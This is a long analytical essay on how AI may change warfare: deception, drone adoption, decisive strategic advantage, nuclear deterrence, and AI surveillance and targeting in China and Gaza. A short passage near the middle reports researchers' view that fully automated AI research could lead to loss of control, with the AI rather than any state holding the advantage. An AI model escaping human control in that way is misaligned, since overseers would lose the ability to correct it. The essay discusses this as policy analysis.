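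In a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, Edward Geist, who later worked on the RAND report, and Marjory Blumenthal argued that AI could help deception more than detection. Many people instead expect AI to make the battlefield transparent by combining data from satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Admirals and generals already expected a transparent battlefield in the 1990s. The RAND report describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead and occasionally reveal a real unit to cause more confusion. Such software could plan deception continuously for a whole army, work that has often depended on a few talented people, as it did before D-Day.

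The report also gives a mathematical reason why finding targets may stay difficult. Combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This is a weak argument, because approximate methods often solve such problems well enough, and a missile strike does not require a perfect picture. The stronger argument is that no AI, however capable, can recover information that the sensors never collected. If a good decoy and a real launcher look the same to every available sensor, it can only guess which is which, although better sensors could still reveal a difference.

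The researchers expect militaries to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and local commanders decide how to reach it. They expect neither a single AI general nor swarms that make all their own decisions. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI would help both think faster without removing that difference. Jamming is another reason to keep mission command, since a unit that loses its connection has to decide for itself.

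Cyber attackers have the advantage today because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. AI could help defenders more than attackers by finding and removing flaws before anyone installs the software. But much of the software that armed forces use is old and cannot be replaced quickly, and an attacker who takes over the AI guarding a network could control the whole network.

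The researchers think the US military may have to change how it fights, because it has long preferred small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons. They call their assessment preliminary, and most of it rests on reasoning rather than combat data. Evidence from Ukraine supports their claims about the value of decoys and of large numbers of cheap weapons, but the drones there still depend too much on people to test the researchers' other claims.

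### Why the American military adopts AI slowly

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of obstacle that slow the adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his main case.

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Technology | US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes |
| Culture | In 2016 the head of the army's aviation centre warned that more drones would take resources from crewed aircraft |
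| Bureaucracy | One office bought a drone's airframe and another bought its warhead |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring the Global Hawk, an older drone |
| Industry | Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the US commercial market |
| Testing | An uncrewed navy helicopter flew a year after the contract but took six more years to enter service |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain fighting the Houthis postponed an AI update he did not trust |
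| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

Together, these obstacles have slowed deployment. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed badly against Russian jamming, while many drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

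Ordering units to use a new system does not make it useful. From 2014 the army paired its Apache attack helicopters with an old drone called the Shadow, which was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units went to war without their Shadows. The army kept the programme until 2025, partly because officers gained more from reporting success than from admitting that the idea had failed. Steckler's own squadron won the army's award for best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

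Some delays in approving new weapons protect soldiers and civilians. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve a drone and can now do so in as little as two weeks, and its soldiers stop using the ones that fail. That works for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but a large autonomous aircraft that mistakes its own side for the enemy would do far more harm. Steckler therefore criticises the Pentagon's decision in May 2025 to cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

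The United States can also move quickly. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. In a war with China, Steckler expects most political and bureaucratic obstacles to disappear within weeks. But the country would still need time to build factories for the batteries, motors and simple chips that American companies now buy from China, and to train hundreds of thousands of people to use and repair the drones.

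Software that only analyses information avoids many of these problems because nobody has to mass-produce or launch it. An American intelligence official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven had raised it to 5,000. The American military has therefore automated much of the search for targets, but it would still need soldiers to occupy them.

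## Could advanced AI give one state a decisive advantage over all others?

Today's drones and targeting software make human-run armies more effective. Some researchers expect a much larger change once AI can do most scientific work by itself, because the first country with such AI could develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond. They often call the result a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

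By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy almost any country, but neither could dictate to the other. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating other countries may therefore be much harder than destroying them. A technology that would have been enough for domination in the year 1000 might not be enough now. To be enough today, an AI lead would have to meet all four conditions for a decisive weapon against every rival at once, including those with nuclear weapons.

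### The argument for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, to make older militaries hopelessly outclassed within years. His main precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, and he attributes the coalition's one-sided victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq's army also made basic mistakes that a better army would have avoided, which weakens the precedent.

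*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and sets out its steps. AI takes over most AI research, so the leader's systems improve faster and its lead grows. The leader then uses these systems to design and mass-produce new weapons. Finally, it uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down everyone else's AI programmes, which makes its position permanent.

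*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates the first step with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do as much thinking as a million researchers. Experiments and computing power would still limit the speed of progress, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents in most disputes while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn nuclear deterrence and leave rivals at that state's mercy. Only the second is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

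Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, could cause. One is the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon". In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. He presents the wonder weapon as a possibility to prepare for, not a prediction.

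Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described a milder outcome in an October 2024 essay. He hopes that a coalition of democracies can turn an AI lead into lasting military superiority and then persuade other countries to cooperate, producing an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the United States without a serious rival. That advantage did not produce the governments Washington wanted in Iraq or Afghanistan, or stop China from becoming a rival.

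Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if it met two conditions. It must bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear powers' ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman do not say whether either will happen, but they think a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating even if both did.

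### Could automated research compress decades of progress?

Military planners assume science will advance at a familiar pace. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead usually takes about ten years. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI could speed up science without speeding up such programmes. A submarine's designers might then have to defend it against discoveries they had expected to be fifty years away.

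AI can produce large jumps in scientific capability. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions of the hardest proteins' shapes rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, reaching the near-experimental accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved in 2020 would have taken until the 2070s. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than a traditional simulation.

Protein folding was unusually well suited to AI, however, because scientists had spent decades measuring structures that AlphaFold could learn from. Generous and colleagues expect AI to save the most where answers are cheap to check. Six experts looking for a new way to break codes might cost over a million dollars a year and produce one promising idea. An AI system could generate and test a thousand algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so it would be worth running even if each one had only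 a tiny chance of working.

AI has since solved several famous problems in mathematics, which fits this pattern because a computer can check a proof. Testing an undersea sensor still takes ships, months at sea and a submarine whose crew is trying to avoid detection. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they noted that a country that had made one would keep it secret.

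James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers and thousands of small decisions, many of them disputed between offices with different interests. The armed forces then have to learn to use the swarm. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), former US navy secretary Richard Danzig compares a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

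### The precedent of electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that most comparisons between AI and earlier weapons choose the wrong kind of technology. An aircraft carrier or a nuclear bomb has a narrow purpose, whereas AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, have many uses and become valuable mainly when people redesign other things around them. For example, factory owners saved little energy when they replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor.

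Armed forces also took decades to electrify. Inventors developed practical generators in the 1870s and 1880s, but military uses of electricity were still multiplying between the world wars. These uses included radio for coordinating fleets, searchlights for night defence, electric motors for submarines and electrical systems for aiming guns. Electricity strengthened armies indirectly too, by making the factories that supplied them more productive.

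Ding and Dafoe argue that a country benefits from a general-purpose technology such as electricity in proportion to its civilian base of engineers, companies and infrastructure. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, during its war with Japan, but it took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910, so it could not electrify its forces as thoroughly. Russia kept up much better with submarines, a narrower technology.

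This history is evidence against a sudden leap, but it does not suggest that a lead will be short. Ding and Dafoe conclude that countries that are behind in a general-purpose technology do not necessarily catch up. Other scholars expected such technologies to spread quickly because private companies develop and sell them widely. If AI resembles electricity, a country with a stronger AI industry could gain a large advantage over several decades. Its rivals would have time to respond, but some might lack the means to do so.

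Those who expect faster change reply that AI, unlike electricity, could speed its own adoption. It could rewrite a factory's software, plan a supply chain or train soldiers to use new weapons. Amadori and colleagues note that if a shortage of chips or power held up research, AI might help design better chips and produce them faster. Aschenbrenner goes further and imagines robot factories that build more robot factories.

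Advanced AI could give a country a sudden lead in code-breaking or hacking well before it produced a lead in missiles. A military can copy software to thousands of machines in a day, but hardware takes longer because someone has to build and test it. AI can shorten the time it takes to design a chip factory, for example, but building one has taken years, and the first robots that might build it faster would have to come from ordinary factories.

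### How long do AI leads last?

The leaders in past technology projects were usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next competitor, as Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of her guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. The gap may be larger, because the leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models.

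Falling AI prices help countries that trail the leader. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. A poorer country could then afford the abilities the leader has today, although the leader would also get more for its money.

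Followers can also learn from the leader's products through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November 2026 (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) that one American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A laboratory can largely prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the revenue from selling that model.

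The laboratories disagree on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains.

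These reports partly measure different things. An AI can do a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster, for instance if every experiment has to wait for the same chips. Google DeepMind's measure, the rate at which its models improve, is closer to what matters for a decisive lead, but one company's index is weak evidence about the whole industry.

The value of a lead depends on both its length and the speed of progress. Suppose two countries' research accelerates by the same factor, but one country's acceleration starts a few months earlier. The table shows how far ahead the leader is once both have accelerated, in years of progress at the old pace.

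| Leader's head start | No speed-up | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 25 years |
| 12 months | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |

To turn a six-month head start into Aschenbrenner's 20-to-30-year lead, the leader would therefore need to speed up research 40 to 60 times and turn the results into working weapons within those six months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half of respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. With today's gaps, even a tenfold speed-up implies a lead in weapons of a few years rather than a few decades.

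The table assumes that the follower accelerates as much as the leader. If research keeps speeding up, a project that starts slightly later can still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, as Bostrom pointed out. The leader might also use its head start to sabotage the follower.

In a comment Grace included in her discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to doubt that a small group could get so far ahead. New technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them, and a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a good argument about a company acting alone, but it is much weaker for the United States, which has about a quarter of the world economy and would need to become only about three times as productive to outproduce everyone else combined.

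The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, longer than any lead in AI now seems likely to last. Soviet spies shortened the monopoly by stealing designs from Los Alamos. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even under wartime security. Stealing an AI model could help a rival more than stealing a bomb design, because the rival could use the model as soon as it had enough chips to run it, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium.

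But progress was also slow during the American nuclear monopoly. Four years after Hiroshima, the American arsenal was still small and relied on propeller-driven bombers. If AI research became ten times faster, a five-month lead would contain as much progress as those four years did. A short lead in AI could therefore be a large one, though construction and political decisions would not speed up to match.

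### A disabling cyber attack

Cyber attack is the route that best fits a sudden leap, because it doesn't require building a factory. Mitre describes a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI finds so many flaws in an enemy's systems that the AI's owner can disable those systems all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but classify it as subnuclear because it would leave the victim's nuclear weapons working.

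Nuclear command systems are harder to reach than power grids because, as Fearon notes, their owners already keep much of them disconnected from outside networks and could disconnect more. Encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect the remaining radio links. The effects of a successful attack might also be temporary. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. An attacker who only blocked a nuclear power's communications would have to destroy its missiles or overthrow its government before communications resumed.

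Defenders could use the same AI to find flaws first, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that many power and water companies leave known flaws unfixed for years because their equipment has to run without interruption or the supplier no longer exists. An attacker with a few months' lead could exploit that delay. It is less clear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the best-protected military systems, and neither side could easily test its plan without revealing it.

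Fearon also suggests that cyber weapons might make attackers more cautious. A general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems cannot be confident that a complicated operation will go as planned. That caution would weaken if one side's AI could reliably clear its own networks of intruders while disrupting the other side's. That ability would also be a serious advantage in a conventional war.

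### Finding or blocking nuclear forces

Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might make second-strike forces vulnerable. Better sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal missile submarines, and AI could track the trucks that carry mobile missiles. A missile defence able to stop whatever survived a first strike would then prevent retaliation. Aschenbrenner suggests that automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

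Submarines matter most, because three NATO countries and Russia rely on them to survive a first strike. Pruet and colleagues describe one way AI might help find them. Superconducting sensors can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, but they need extreme cold, which makes them hard to deploy across an ocean. AI might discover materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed such a discovery when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040.

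Fearon considers a reliable disarming strike unlikely even so. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned at nearly the same time, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real target. Suppose, for example, that a country has 200 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of failure of no more than about one in 20,000 for each launcher.

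Real failures would be correlated, because one good sensor could reveal every submarine and one unexpected defence could hide them all. This makes both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than the calculation suggests, and the attacker would have only its own models for judging which to expect. A government might accept that risk if it thought it was about to suffer a nuclear attack anyway. It would have much less reason to take the risk to gain dominance it did not need.

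The target could also make the problem harder by adding decoys, moving launchers at random and keeping more bombers in the air. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon mentions that Russia could hide missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States in Lake Superior, out of reach of an enemy navy. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a desperate state might smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, also doubt that AI could make a state confident enough of escaping nuclear retaliation.

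Generous and colleagues give the best answer to these sceptics. They agree that the United States could probably always find some way to retaliate, but doubt that it could modify its present forces quickly enough if science accelerated. They recommend preparing many different means of retaliation in advance. Some measures, such as dispersing mobile launchers, take only hours or days. Other fast measures are dangerous. Ordering crews to launch as soon as they receive a warning, for example, could start a war by mistake.

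Fearon acknowledges that no arrangement of submarines would help if superintelligence could control the minds of generals. But he argues that nobody can plan for a technology with unlimited imagined powers, and he prefers to start from what even superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict a commander's private coin toss. This approach is sensible, but it can only rule out some methods. Someone in 1900 who listed everything an enemy could do within the known laws of physics would have missed the atom bomb.

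Nuclear deterrence also protects some countries much better than others. Russia and the United States have thousands of warheads on many kinds of launcher. North Korea has far fewer and would be easier to disarm, but Fearon uses it to show that even a small arsenal can be a strong deterrent, since no great power dares to invade it even though its economy is tiny. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and subnuclear dominance might be enough against those without a nuclear-armed protector.

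### Mass-produced weapons and the problem of rule

Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to produce autonomous drones by the billion. Under Lanchester's square law, that many drones would be formidable wherever they could all reach the battle. But factories on that scale would need enormous amounts of metal, batteries and electricity, and their construction would be visible by satellite. China already makes most of the world's commercial drones, so it might also be better placed than the United States to build such factories, even if American AI were ahead.

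Fearon doubts that better AI would make conquest easier in general. Attackers have to cross open ground, so better surveillance and targeting should help defenders at least as much, as it has in Ukraine. A state with an early lead could still seize territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent than avoiding nuclear war. He compares wars between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A huge drone fleet would help its owner on the battlefield, but could not make the opponent care less about what it might lose.

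Domination also has a political side that Katzke and Futerman's two requirements leave out. A leading state that wanted only to stop its rivals from building advanced AI would not have to occupy them. It could threaten or destroy their data centres, which are large, expensive and hard to hide. This makes the last step of the dominance doctrine easier than conquest. Keeping the rivals from rebuilding would be harder, since they could move the work underground, as Iran did with its missile factories. The leading state would need inspectors on their territory, a cooperative government there, or a willingness to keep bombing for years.

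### What rivals would do in the meantime

A country that expected to lose everything to a rival's AI would have a strong reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this makes a strategic monopoly nearly unattainable, since rivals could hack the leader's training runs, sabotage its power supply or bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major AI powers.

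Katzke and Futerman's own historical examples are less reassuring, because they involve threats and attacks that were proposed but never carried out. After 1945 Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Both countries got the bomb. Governments may be just as reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres based on a forecast. Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker could hope to keep a limited strike from escalating, especially if it used cyber weapons. They recommend a verified agreement not to build superintelligence, because they think each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other.

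Whether any state attacks depends partly on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind. If the leader's advantage grows slowly, attacking would harm that country more than waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, waiting looks worse. Rendall and colleagues add that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so they may disagree about who is ahead. A state could start a war to stop a rival from developing a weapon that would never have worked.

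In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper from April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States reduce that pressure by making its AI industry more resilient to attack and developing ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The idea draws on the Cold War, when forces that could ride out a first strike gave leaders less reason to shoot first. The strategy does not depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

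Resilience creates a problem for the sabotage theory, however, because rivals are less able to stop a country's bid for dominance if its data centres can survive an attack. Under rideout, rivals must instead rely on countermeasures to stay safe from one another. Rideout is the better choice if advantages in AI are gradual or temporary, but it is riskier than sabotage if a single breakthrough could overcome every countermeasure.

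The rapid progress that would make a state's lead in AI decisive could also prevent that state from benefiting from it. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be equally dangerous to the country that built it, and that very rapid growth in its abilities would leave people the least time to make it safe. Hendrycks and colleagues think that fully automated AI research at top speed would probably lead to a loss of control. In that case, the AI might hold the advantage instead of any state.

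### How far can past weapons predict this one?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs, whose advantage was decisive. Readers of Grace's discussion disagreed about what that case shows. A few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire, and Pizarro soon did much the same in Peru. But both expeditions had many local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. The Spanish and the peoples they conquered had also developed separately for thousands of years, whereas Chinese and American researchers read each other's papers.

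AI is most often compared to nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Critics object that AI has countless civilian uses, is hard to detect and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, for example by showing that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. This is a good defence of using nuclear history to think about policy, but it does not justify predicting AI's effects from the outcome of the nuclear monopoly.

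Counting past cases does not settle the question either. None of Krepinevich's ten or so military revolutions gave one state control over all others, but ten is a small sample. Even if each had a one-in-four chance of doing so, there would be about a one-in-eighteen chance that none did. The cases also differ too much for such odds to mean much, and none of the ten inventions could help design the next one, as advanced AI might.

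Earlier weapons failed to give one state a decisive advantage because rivals had time to copy or counter them. Germany copied the *Dreadnought*, soldiers got gas masks, and Britain built destroyers to fight torpedo boats. Very fast AI research would weaken this protection, because a rival might face the next weapon before it had an answer to the last. But a country with missile submarines already at sea could still retaliate with nuclear weapons even if it had not caught up with the leader, provided the leader could not find the submarines.

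## Could advanced AI end guerrilla war and terrorism, or strengthen them?

Guerrillas survive because soldiers cannot tell them from civilians, and because holding a country takes more soldiers than most governments are willing to send and lose. Machine guns, bombers and guided weapons changed neither fact, since none of them could recognise a person, run a town or police a street. AI might help with all three, which is the best reason to think it could affect guerrilla war differently than earlier weapons did.

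### Finding insurgents by computer

Software could combine phone records, camera footage, payments and informers' reports to pick out people who meet in secret or move at night. No earlier government had enough staff to do this for a whole population. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, came closest, and it needed about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people.

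Even imperfect AI could make a difference, because in the Lanchester-type models a small share of aimed fire brings most of the gain. Better aim would also reduce recruitment. In Kress and Szechtman's model, insurgents facing an army that aimed 90 per cent of its fire correctly could replace their losses only if each civilian death produced more than nine recruits.

The main difficulty is that insurgents are rare. Suppose that software scores everyone in a territory of 2.1 million people, of whom 35,000 are militants, roughly the figures for Gaza in 2023. If it flags 90 per cent of the militants, how useful its list is depends on how many civilians it also flags by mistake.

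| Civilians flagged by mistake | People on the list | Share of the list who are militants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 238,000 | 13% |
| 1% | 52,000 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | 94% |

If software correctly identifies 90 per cent of insurgents and 90 per cent of civilians, nearly seven out of eight people on its list of suspected insurgents would still be civilians. Where only one person in a thousand is an insurgent, even the software in the last row would list slightly more civilians than insurgents.

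### Robots as occupiers

The usual planning rule of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants implies a force of 1.8 million for a country of Iran's size, more than the whole active American military. Robots could supply such numbers if they were cheap enough to make. By a common estimate, keeping one American soldier in Afghanistan cost about $1 million a year, so even an expensive robot could save money if it did the same job. Language models could also help with government paperwork and interpreting, which foreign armies have rarely had enough people to do.

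An occupier that lost only machines might stay much longer, because deaths cause much of the war-weariness that Mack blamed for the defeats of strong powers. But the war in Afghanistan suggests that low casualties are not enough to make an occupier stay. Fewer than 30 American service members died there each year from 2015 to 2021, and the United States still left because its leaders no longer expected to win.

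Nobody has tried to occupy a town with robots. The robots used in Ukraine mostly carry supplies, need human crews and cannot search a house. A robot police force is therefore speculative. If robotics advances substantially, a government could probably automate checkpoints and patrols well before arrests or searches.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is better evidence that AI helps a government control people it already rules. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition software in the three months after unrest.

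This made it hard to tell whether the software worked, since the places with the most unrest also bought the most of it. The researchers therefore used the weather, because when people are protesting in one part of China, rain or thunder in another part affects whether people there join in. If the software works, weather that favours protest should lead to less protest where the police already own more AI.

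An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, a typical difference between areas, cut the effect of such weather by a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half, while cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by other government departments made no significant difference, so the result probably does not just reflect competent or modern local government. The estimate for software alone is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to a half.

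Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can replace some, but not all, of the people used to control a population.

The study covers protests, not armed rebellion, in a country whose government already firmly controlled its territory. Its records of unrest come from news reports, which China censors, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors may treat differently. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. The software they studied is now old, though, and current software could be more effective. Other governments can buy similar systems, since winning a police contract after local unrest tripled a firm's chance of starting to export.

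Xinjiang, in China's far west, is a case closer to counterinsurgency. Uyghur militants killed dozens of people in attacks in 2013 and 2014. Police later began using a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to choose people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the system's app in 2019 and found that using too much electricity or avoiding the front door could make someone a suspect. China says the region has had no terrorist attack since early 2017.

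But the authorities in Xinjiang also advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a single year and detained perhaps a million people, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. The government could use a list full of mistakes because it was willing to lock up almost anyone on it.

### Israeli targeting in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza. One tracked mobile phones to monitor whether people had left areas the army told them to evacuate. Another, the Gospel, listed buildings to attack. The most controversial was Lavender, the source of the reported list of up to 37,000 suspected militants. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with people in a dataset that included some civil defence workers.

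Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, according to the +972 article as quoted by Longreads (2024). The Conversation describes another system covered in the same reporting, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a suspect came home, often to his family.

These accounts rely on unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

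The reported error rate of about 10 per cent came from a check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 people, or about one civilian in 560. That would be remarkably accurate for software that scored two million people, but it would still be a terrible basis for bombing someone after 20 seconds of review.

Misidentification was probably not the main reason so many civilians died. Suppose that each strike on a suspect's home kills the suspect and two other people. Militants then make up 30 per cent of the dead if nine in ten suspects are militants, and 33 per cent if all of them are. Perfect identification would therefore save few lives unless the army also attacked suspects away from their families or used smaller weapons. These hypothetical percentages are close to Kress and MacKay's assumption that about a third of Israeli fire was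 accurate. At that level of accuracy, one new recruit for every two civilian deaths would be enough to sustain an insurgency in Kress and Szechtman's model.

By the end of July 2026, the war had killed 73,341 people in Gaza, 1,209 of them since the ceasefire, according to 24.hu's *A Hamász beleegyezett a Gázai övezet lefegyverzésébe* (2026). Hamas was much weaker but had survived. Gândul's *Paradoxul din Gaza* cites an estimate by Israeli security agencies that it has 30,000 to 40,000 members, about as many as before the war. Hamas has only a few hundred rockets left, and its recruits get only classroom training because Israel would attack any exercise in the open. Surveillance has evidently stopped Hamas from preparing like an army, but not from recruiting.

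It hasn't stopped Hamas from governing either. Most of Gaza's people live in the part that Israel does not occupy, where Hamas collects taxes, manages aid and keeps order. Hamas agreed in July to disarm but had not done so by 26 November, when The Straits Times' *Israel defence minister threatens to displace 1 million Gazans* reported that Israel had killed three senior members in three days.

Popularity does not explain Hamas's survival, since its support among Palestinians fell from 35 per cent in late 2025 to 19 per cent in October 2026, according to a poll cited by Gândul. Ynet's *Hamas survived Israel’s military assault* attributes its survival to the Israeli government's failure to choose anyone to replace it. Israel's defence minister had warned his colleagues in March 2024 that they could not bring Hamas down without another authority to govern in its place. Even with better targeting,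 the government would still have had to choose that authority.

The war in Gaza is good evidence that AI-assisted bombing does not by itself end an insurgency. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do for an occupier that wanted to stay and govern, because Israel mostly used AI to choose targets.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against protesters. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. But refusal often fails. Xu went to prison, and other commanders led the troops into Beijing, where the troops killed at least hundreds of people.

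Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even dictatorships remain partly tied to their subjects' interests because they need people to serve as soldiers and police. If a government does too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or let others do so. Automated police and armies would remove that limit, and better surveillance would let the government break up protests before they grew.

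Taxes work in a similar way. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by AI profits. This could happen without any plan to oppress people, since governments might automate their forces simply because their rivals do. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Strikes, sabotage or an economic collapse could interrupt that progress.

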